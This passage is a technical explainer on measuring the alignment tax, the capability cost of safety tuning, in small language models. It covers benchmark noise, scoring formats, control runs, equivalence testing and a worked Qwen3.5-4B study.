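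Cost is a common reason for having only one run. Each model that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and they say this kept them from measuring variation between seeds. But high costs don't justify reading too much into a small test. Bekbayev and colleagues describe losses of 4 to 33%, but the 33% comes from HumanEval, where one model solved 20 of 164 programming problems and the other 15.

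Noise can mislead in either direction, but a common way of defining the tax turns it into a loss. In *SAVeR²* (2026), the safety tax equals the drop in reasoning performance from the base model, and is zero if performance stays the same or rises. Suppose a researcher applies this rule to measured scores, and tuning has no real effect. If the measured change has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average tax will be

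$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,-\text{change})] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

With an error of 1 point, models that lost nothing would show an average tax of 0.4 points. If small models' scores vary more from seed to seed, which is plausible, they would also show a larger false tax.

### How the choice of test changes the tax

Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on conversations and then used DPO to train a small added layer on human preferences. At each token, their method combines the raw scores, or logits, that the model produces with and without the added layer:

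$$h = \lambda\, h_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{original}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the layer has no effect, at $\lambda = 1$ the model behaves as trained, and at $\lambda = 2$ the trained change is twice as strong. The scores use no solved examples:

| Strength | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 71.4 | 82.2 | 59.8 | 57.0 |
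| $\lambda = 1$ | 70.4 | 72.7 | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| $\lambda = 2$ | 69.3 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 54.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.1 points on MMLU and 16.7 on GSM8K at double strength, and 1.0 and 9.5 at the strength used in training. The difference between the benchmarks remains after correcting MMLU for guessing. At double strength, the model lost about 4% of its margin above chance on MMLU and 20% of its GSM8K score. The GSM8K drop is much too large to come from the choice of questions, although a change in how the model writes its answers could account for some of it.

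Someone who took the MMLU figure as the 7B tax would expect a small model to lose little, while someone using the GSM8K figure would expect a serious loss. Comparing GSM8K at 7B with MMLU at 1.5B could make the tax appear to depend on model size even if it doesn't. GSM8K scores don't always fall, either. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.6 points on it at normal strength, and in *QA-LIGN* (2025), a different method of safety training raised GSM8K accuracy by about 4% over the starting model.

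An average can hide the same problem. When Tice and colleagues added their documents throughout pretraining, the average over seven tests was 4 points lower than without them. Scores on ARC-Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points and MMLU by 2, while the score on a test of following instructions did not fall.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, but they report no MMLU or GSM8K results for either. These small models can be compared with the larger ones only on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades a two-part conversation out of 10. In the second part, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 7.0 to 6.7 at normal strength and 5.6 at double strength. Zhu and colleagues call this an alignment tax and attribute it to preference data that contained only single exchanges. With the same method, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 5.3 to 6.6 at normal strength and 6.7 at double strength. The 7B loss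 would have been a poor prediction for the 1.5B model, and also for the 7B model under ordinary DPO, which changed all the parameters and raised the second-part score to 7.8.

### Why small models go missing

Researchers sometimes leave small models out because their scores are hard to interpret. Yoon and colleagues tested whether safety training reduces helpfulness more in some languages than in others. They compared each model with a copy whose refusal mechanism had been disabled, and had another model judge which answer was more helpful. They chose the most capable model in each of four families because smaller ones follow instructions less well in languages other than English, which would distort the comparison.

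This was a sensible choice for the study's question, but if other researchers do the same, published estimates will come mainly from models that are easy to measure. The direction of the resulting bias is unknown, because the missing models might have lost more capability, or they might have lost less because they had less to begin with.

### Parameter count as a guide

A 7B model and a small one often don't differ in the ways these objections assume. In the OLMES comparison, StableLM2-1.6B scored 40.4% on MMLU and OLMo-7B scored 40.5%, each in its better format. But OLMo-7B needed cloze scoring to reach that score, so StableLM2-1.6B, the newer model, is the better subject for a letter-format test.

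Two models that score equally on one test may not do so on another. The 1.5B reasoning model that Wang and colleagues started from solved 78.2% of MATH500, more than the 65.2% they report for a Qwen2.5 7B chat model. On MMLU-Pro it was well behind, at 34.5% against 51.2%. A 7B model can also score near chance. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports a GPQA score of 23.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A model's starting score on a test and its skill with the test's format are better guides than its parameter count to whether a loss would be visible. Even so, two models with equal scores might still forget different amounts.

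### How few studies relate the tax to size

Reviews of the field offer little help. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as inevitable, stating that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. The gains at 8B and 32B described above don't fit that definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more careful and treats the tax as dependent on training and testing conditions.

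*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes a framework for measuring how the effort needed to correct various risks changes as models grow, and applies reduced versions of it in two studies. Its table of previously published trends cites only three works on the alignment tax: the two early Anthropic papers and the study by Lin and colleagues. Canale credits only the Anthropic papers with relating the tax to model size. The table omits InstructGPT, which covered three sizes, and the study by Wang and colleagues, which covered five, but the list would still be very short with both included.

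Canale also proposes measuring how much capability each model loses in reaching the same level of safety. In the five-size experiment, the same examples raised the safety score from 35.8% to 90.3% at 1.5B and from 68.4% to 96.1% at 32B, so the smaller model changed more but was still less safe. It might have lost more capability than the scores show if it had been trained to reach 96%.

Bai and colleagues warned about the opposite error, extrapolating from small models to large ones. A result in Canale shows why a straight line can fail in both directions. Suppose the total cost of making a model safe is a sum of terms that grow with size $N$ at different rates, for example

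$$B(N) = N^{0.5} + N^{1.5}$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope of this curve is 1.0 at $N=1$, 0.6 at a tenth of that size, and 1.4 at ten times that size. A straight line that matches the curve at $N=1$ and has slope 1 underestimates the tax at both other sizes. It predicts 0.20 instead of 0.35 for the smaller model and 20 instead of 35 for the larger one. Nobody has shown that the alignment tax follows a curve of this kind, and the published measurements are too few and too noisy to check.

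## How to test a small model for a real loss

The most reliable way to find the alignment tax of a 1.5B model is to measure it on that model instead of adjusting a 7B model's result. This takes more than one score before tuning and one after, but many of the extra measurements need no further training.

### Tests with room to fall

A test can reveal a loss only if the untuned model starts far enough above chance. Suppose researchers want 90% power to detect the loss of a tenth of the model's margin over chance, and 10% of marks change between right and wrong. A tenth of the margin must then be at least 3.24 standard errors, so the lowest usable starting score is

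$$S_{\min} = c + 10 \times 3.24 \times \text{SE}$$

where $c$ is the chance level. The last two columns give scores that Gu and colleagues measured, using each model's better format.

| Test (questions) | Lowest usable starting score | OLMo-1B | StableLM2-1.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (14,042) | 33.6 | 33.4 | 40.4 |
| HellaSwag (10,042) | 35.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| ARC-Easy (2,376) | 46.0 | 68.3 | 75.3 |
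| PIQA (1,838) | 73.9 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 28.2 | – | – |
| ARC-Challenge (1,172) | 54.9 | 38.6 | 50.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 97.8 | – | – |

Both models score far enough above chance on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy for a loss to show. ARC-Challenge has too few questions to reveal a real loss in either model, and GPQA Diamond is useless for this test at any realistic score. Variation between seeds raises the threshold for detecting a loss on all of these benchmarks.

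Researchers should also use every question in a test, because a before-and-after study with 1,000 questions can reliably detect only losses of about 3.2 points or more. OLMES draws 1,000 questions from most tests that have more than 1,500, because Gu and colleagues expect differences in things like prompt formatting to outweigh the precision gained from more questions. But a before-and-after study keeps the prompt fixed, so formatting differences don't arise.

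### Both formats, with the options rotated

Each model should answer the same questions in both formats, before and after tuning. In the letter format, each four-option question should appear in all four cyclic orders, so that a switch from favoring D to favoring A can't create a loss.

Rotation doesn't help if a model has become worse at using letters, so the study also needs cloze scores. Abbas and colleagues recommend accepting a cloze result only if several normalisations agree on its direction and significance. They also warn against using letter scores to check cloze scores, because the two formats measured different changes in their models even after rotation. This warning matters most for models that can barely use letters. If a model handles both formats well, real forgetting should lower both scores, so a drop in only one suggests a problem with the format.

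The numerical precision should stay the same too. When Abbas and colleagues ran six small models, changing which questions the computer processed together altered 0.8% to 6.4% of the answers at 8 bits and at most 0.6% at 16 bits. Researchers who save the probability of every option can apply a different scoring rule later without rerunning the model.

Testers should not keep whichever format gives the higher score, because a switch of format could then look like a gain in ability. OLMES and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the OLMo 2 models, do keep the higher score, but they apply this rule to base models. Gu and colleagues say OLMES is meant for models that haven't yet had instruction or safety tuning.

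The rule can also make noise look like a gain. Suppose cloze is clearly better before tuning, but the two formats have equal true scores afterwards. If their measured scores have independent errors of size $\sigma$, the higher one is on average $0.56\sigma$ too high, and this bias affects only the score after tuning. On ARC-Challenge, where the sampling error is about 1.4 points, the bias could reach 0.8 points, though it is smaller if the errors are correlated. Reporting the change within each format avoids both problems.

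### The MMLU variant for small models

Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025), a group led by the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, faced the floor effect while pretraining small models. In *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, they invited teams to design science tests that work early in training. They supplied models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, in two designs per size, with checkpoints up to 200 billion tokens.

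On standard MMLU, scores followed no clear pattern by model size until about 180 billion training tokens, when one of the 3B models pulled ahead. The competition's baseline test, MMLU-var, puts the questions in a cloze format. It ranked the models by size throughout training and also separated the two designs at each size.

Yagoubi and colleagues also rated existing tests. The first rating below reflects how steadily scores rose during training. The second reflects how much higher a 1B model trained on science-rich text scored than a 1B model trained on ordinary web text.

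| Test | Steady rise | Sensitivity to science training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-var | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| SciQ | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K | 0.66 | 0.37 |

HellaSwag gave the smoothest results, but its scores did not reflect the benefit of science training. A model could therefore lose scientific knowledge while its HellaSwag score stayed flat, so a study also needs MMLU-var or ARC-Easy. SciQ is less suitable because the correct answer appears word for word in 82% of its prompts.

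According to TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a retrospective written with the winning teams, MMLU-var scores each answer option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This favours short options, so a tuning study should also report scores under another normalisation.

One winning team, Morai, kept only the half of MMLU on which the probability of the correct answer had risen most during pretraining. Together with a new scoring formula, this raised the competition score from about 0.73 for the baseline to 0.80. Researchers who select questions this way should use a different model from the one they are about to tune. Otherwise, some questions would be selected because that checkpoint happened to do well on them, and its score on those questions could fall after further training without any forgetting.

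### Written answers

At least one test should require written answers, since that is what users receive. GSM8K works if the model's starting score is high enough for a drop to show, and short factual questions without answer choices could also work.

Tolerant marking accepts a correct answer in a different form, such as "1" for "Item 1". Yuan sorted answers into four groups: exact matches, correct answers in another form, wrong answers, and answers the program couldn't read. Keeping the groups separate shows whether a lower score comes from more mistakes or from a change in format. Researchers should set the marking rules before the main training runs and apply them to the untuned model too, because a rule written to raise the tuned model's score could hide a real loss.

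### Repeated training and a control run

Repeating the safety tuning with several seeds shows whether a loss comes from the method or from one unlucky run. Even if the loss recurs across seeds, the safety content may not be the cause, because any further training might have produced the same loss.

A control run answers that question. Researchers take the same starting model and train it on an equal amount of harmless data, with the same learning rate, number of steps and chat template. The cost of the safety content is then

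$$(S_{\text{safety}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{before}}) = S_{\text{safety}} - S_{\text{control}}$$

For example, suppose a model scores 40.0 before training, 38.5 after safety tuning and 38.8 after control training. The total loss is 1.5 points, but the safety content accounts for only 0.3 of them. The 0.3 comes from comparing the two trained models, so a starting checkpoint that happened to score too high can't inflate it. This comparison requires a second set of training runs, which has its own seed variation.

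*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) gives a reason for this precaution. Across 150 checkpoints fine-tuned from two base models on two general-purpose datasets, safety scores varied with the dataset, the length of training and the seed. Because these were safety scores, the size of any similar effect on capability is unknown.

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a usable way to build the control data. The researchers generated 1,000 English prompts and responses, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and used them to train six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters with three seeds each. They also translated the data to train the models in other languages. A control for DPO would need pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead.

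The control answers should be about as long as the safety answers. If the safety model is trained on one-sentence refusals and the control model on long explanations, they may answer test questions differently even if they are equally capable.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose safety tuning lowers a model's true accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 1 point. If 10% of its answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error of the measured change is 0.92 points, and only about 19% of studies would find a significant loss. The rest would report no significant difference, which a careless reader would take to mean that the tax was zero.

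*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that failing to find a significant difference is not evidence that there is none. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models stored at lower precision: "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable". If a non-significant result counted as evidence of no loss, a weak study would be the easiest way to show that a model had lost nothing.

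An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that little changed. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual form, two one-sided tests (TOST). Researchers choose the smallest change that would matter, $m$, before seeing the results. They then test two hypotheses:

$$H_1:\ \Delta \le -m \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_2:\ \Delta \ge m$$

If we reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, we can conclude that the change is smaller than $m$ in either direction. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. If only a loss matters, rejecting $H_1$ is enough.

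A change can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, compared scores in the two languages using an equivalence margin of 10 points. All 12 models were equivalent within that margin, although four showed statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points.

The choice of margin therefore needs to be justified. Abbas and colleagues ran equivalence tests on calibration error, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They chose a margin of 0.02 because it was several times the average difference between repeat runs (0.0035) and far below the largest loss in their original evaluation (0.154). Of the 80 changes they tested, 48 passed the equivalence test. Researchers studying the alignment tax could choose a margin in a similar way.

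A margin set in raw points can miss a total loss of ability when a model starts near chance. The invented model started at 27.4% on letter-format MMLU, so losing all its ability on the test would lower its expected score by only 2.4 points. With a margin of 3 points and a large enough test, it would still count as equivalent to the original. Setting the margin at one tenth of the difference between the starting score and chance avoids this. For the model's cloze score of 35.2%, that margin is 1.0 point.

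Smaller margins require more questions and more tuned runs. To have 90% power when the true score has not changed, a test needs a standard error of at most $m/3.29$, where $m$ is the margin. If 10% of marks change, a 1-point margin takes about 10,800 questions, even without seed variation. If scores also vary between seeds by 0.8 points, a study on MMLU needs about 30 tuned runs for a 1-point margin and 3 for a 2-point margin. Either study needs a few more runs because the researchers have to estimate the seed variation.

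### The Qwen3.5-4B study

Yuan's November 2026 study comes close to this design. Yuan started with a Qwen3.5-4B model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on company filings. Most of the preference pairs then trained the model to favour detailed answers of about 200 words over shorter ones without figures or dates. The rest trained it to name the right software tool.

Before the main runs, Yuan fixed the marking rules and a margin of 5 points, or 8 of the 160 questions in each task. A task counted as equivalent if the 90% intervals across seeds and across questions both lay within the margin, and the score changed by no more than 5 points for at least seven of the eight seeds.

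| Task | Accuracy, before → after | Change | 90% interval across seeds | 90% interval across questions | Range of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 → 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | −3.75 to +2.50 |
| Command | 98.75 → 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | −6.25 to −1.88 |
| Sorting | 93.75 → 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | −45.00 to −16.87 |

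Extraction met all three conditions. With one seed instead of eight, Yuan could have reported anything from a 3.75-point loss to a 2.5-point gain.

The command task shows why both intervals are necessary. Its accuracy clearly fell, and the interval across seeds lies within the margin. But the 45 newly wrong answers came from only 17 questions, and 28 of those answers came from just five questions. A different set of questions might have shown a larger loss, so the interval across questions extends past −5 and the task failed the test.

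In sorting, accuracy fell by far more than the margin with every seed. At the end of training, 10.6% of the answers weren't valid labels and 25.8% were valid but wrong, so more lenient scoring would still have counted most of the errors as wrong.

Partway through training, average extraction accuracy was 0.616 under exact matching but 0.988 when the scoring allowed for differences in format. For one seed, exact matching rejected 72 of the 160 answers, and 69 of those differed from the answer key only in how they wrote the section number.

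Yuan found this problem in trial runs with two seeds and wrote the tolerant rule in response. The main study repeated those two seeds and added six new ones, which gave the rule a fair test. All three verdicts were the same with the new seeds alone. The dates of the analysis plan rely on Yuan's own records, because the files became public only in October 2026.

The study tested one 4B model and used no safety data, so it doesn't measure an alignment tax for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The three tasks were narrow, and at least 81 of the extraction questions shared a company and filing section with the preference data. That overlap may have helped preserve the extraction skill. The study had no control run on other data, so it's unclear whether the preference pairs caused the sorting loss or other training would have done the same. Its method is more useful here than its numbers, but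 it would need many more questions to detect a loss of 1 or 2 points.

### Scores based on probabilities

Accuracy changes only when a different option wins. Researchers can get a finer measure from the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, often expressed as bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}{\text{number of bytes in the answer}}$$

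A byte is roughly one letter of English text, and a lower value is better. In the earlier question about the Earth's core, the model gave "iron" a probability of 12%, which is 0.76 bits per byte. If tuning halves the probability of every option, the value rises to 1.01, even though "iron" is still the most probable option and tuning may not have removed any knowledge.

Heineman and colleagues found that bits per byte gave a better signal-to-noise ratio, even on tasks that small models almost never solve. But a team in the TII competition got worse results on MMLU-Pro with a similar measure than with accuracy, and concluded that features such as answer length can distort that measure.

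Yuan's results show that the probability a model gives the correct answer can track its performance poorly after preference training. The last column gives the average probability of each token in the correct answer, as a share of its value before training.

| Task | Change in accuracy | Probability remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −0.55 | 86% |
| Command | −3.52 | 35% |
| Sorting | −30.16 | 23% |

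The probabilities fell by similar factors in the command and sorting tasks, but accuracy fell more than eight times as far in sorting. Someone who saw only the command task's probabilities might have expected a much larger drop in its accuracy than actually occurred.

Comparing the correct answer with the wrong ones removes part of this problem. Another winning team, Noor, subtracted the log-probability of the most probable wrong option from that of the correct one. This difference stays the same if every option becomes half as likely. In Yuan's extraction task, the correct answers became less probable, but the incorrect answers chosen for comparison lost two to three and a half times as much log-probability. The model therefore improved on the relative measure while getting worse on the absolute one, and its accuracy hardly changed.

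Even the relative measure can mislead if tuning favours a style that some answer options share. Probability scores are useful for finding changes too small to affect accuracy, but a fall in them isn't enough to establish an alignment tax.

### What would settle the invented case

The hypothetical 1.5B model lost 1.5 points on MMLU with letter scoring, 0.2 on MMLU with cloze scoring and 1.4 on ARC-Challenge with cloze scoring. The 90% interval for the MMLU cloze change is −0.6 to +0.2, which is within the 1-point margin, but it accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. If scores also vary by 0.8 points between seeds, the interval widens to about −1.6 to +1.2 and the model no longer passes the test. For ARC-Challenge, the interval from the choice of questions alone is −2.9 to +0.1, which is too wide to establish a loss or rule out a large one.

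Several explanations remain:

| Possible explanation | How to test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours different letters | Rescore MMLU with letters in all four orders | The 1.5-point drop mostly disappears |
| It has become worse at using letters | Give both models the same short format training | The letter scores become equal |
| The seed was unlucky | Tune the model with four more seeds | The average drop is close to zero |
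| Any further training has this effect | Train five control models | They lose about as much |
| The ARC-Challenge drop came from the choice of questions | Add the 2,376 questions of ARC-Easy | No similar drop appears there |
| Tuning changed the probabilities of answer texts | Try other normalisations and ask for written answers | The drop depends on the scoring rule |
| The model lost knowledge | All of the above | Rotated letters, cloze and written answers all get worse across seeds, and by more than in the control |

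The last row describes a loss caused by the safety content. If the control models forget just as much, the loss is still real, but making the safety data gentler probably won't prevent it.

The developers should start by rescoring the two models they already have. If rotating the options removes the letter-format drop, they don't need to train more models to explain it. The most likely explanation is still a change in how the model uses letters. The ARC-Challenge result is harder to settle because, even with the ARC-Easy questions added, the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be about 1.7 points. The easier questions may also test knowledge that is less likely to be lost.

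### Cost, and what to report from a single run

The full design has 11 models: the original, five safety-tuned and five control. On MMLU, each model needs 12 short runs per question: four for the rotated letters, four for cloze and four for the no-question normalisation. That makes about 169,000 runs per model. Yagoubi and colleagues estimate that a 3B model needs about 6 GB of graphics memory for this kind of testing, which a free online notebook can provide. Yuan trained all eight 4B models on the data-science site Kaggle, using T4s, which are older, modest chips. Many researchers can therefore afford light tuning of small models, though repeating a full RLHF pipeline costs much more.

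When the budget allows only two training runs, a second safety run with a different seed is usually more useful than a control run. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds, the difference between one safety run and one control run has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which is as large as many of the effects under study.

If researchers can do only one run, they should report the change in each format, how many answers changed in each direction, and a confidence interval labeled as excluding seed variation. They can add a wider interval based on the spread from a similar study. The spread among the last few checkpoints can serve as a rough substitute, but Heineman and colleagues tested that shortcut only in pretraining.

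*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) suggests two further figures: the smallest effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors, and the smallest margin that would contain the whole 90% interval. For the invented model's ARC-Challenge result, these are 2.6 and 2.9 points. Because the second figure comes from the data, it only rules out larger changes and doesn't establish equivalence. The developers could say that this run probably didn't lower the model's score by more than 2.9 points on questions like these, but not that safety tuning does no harm to performance.
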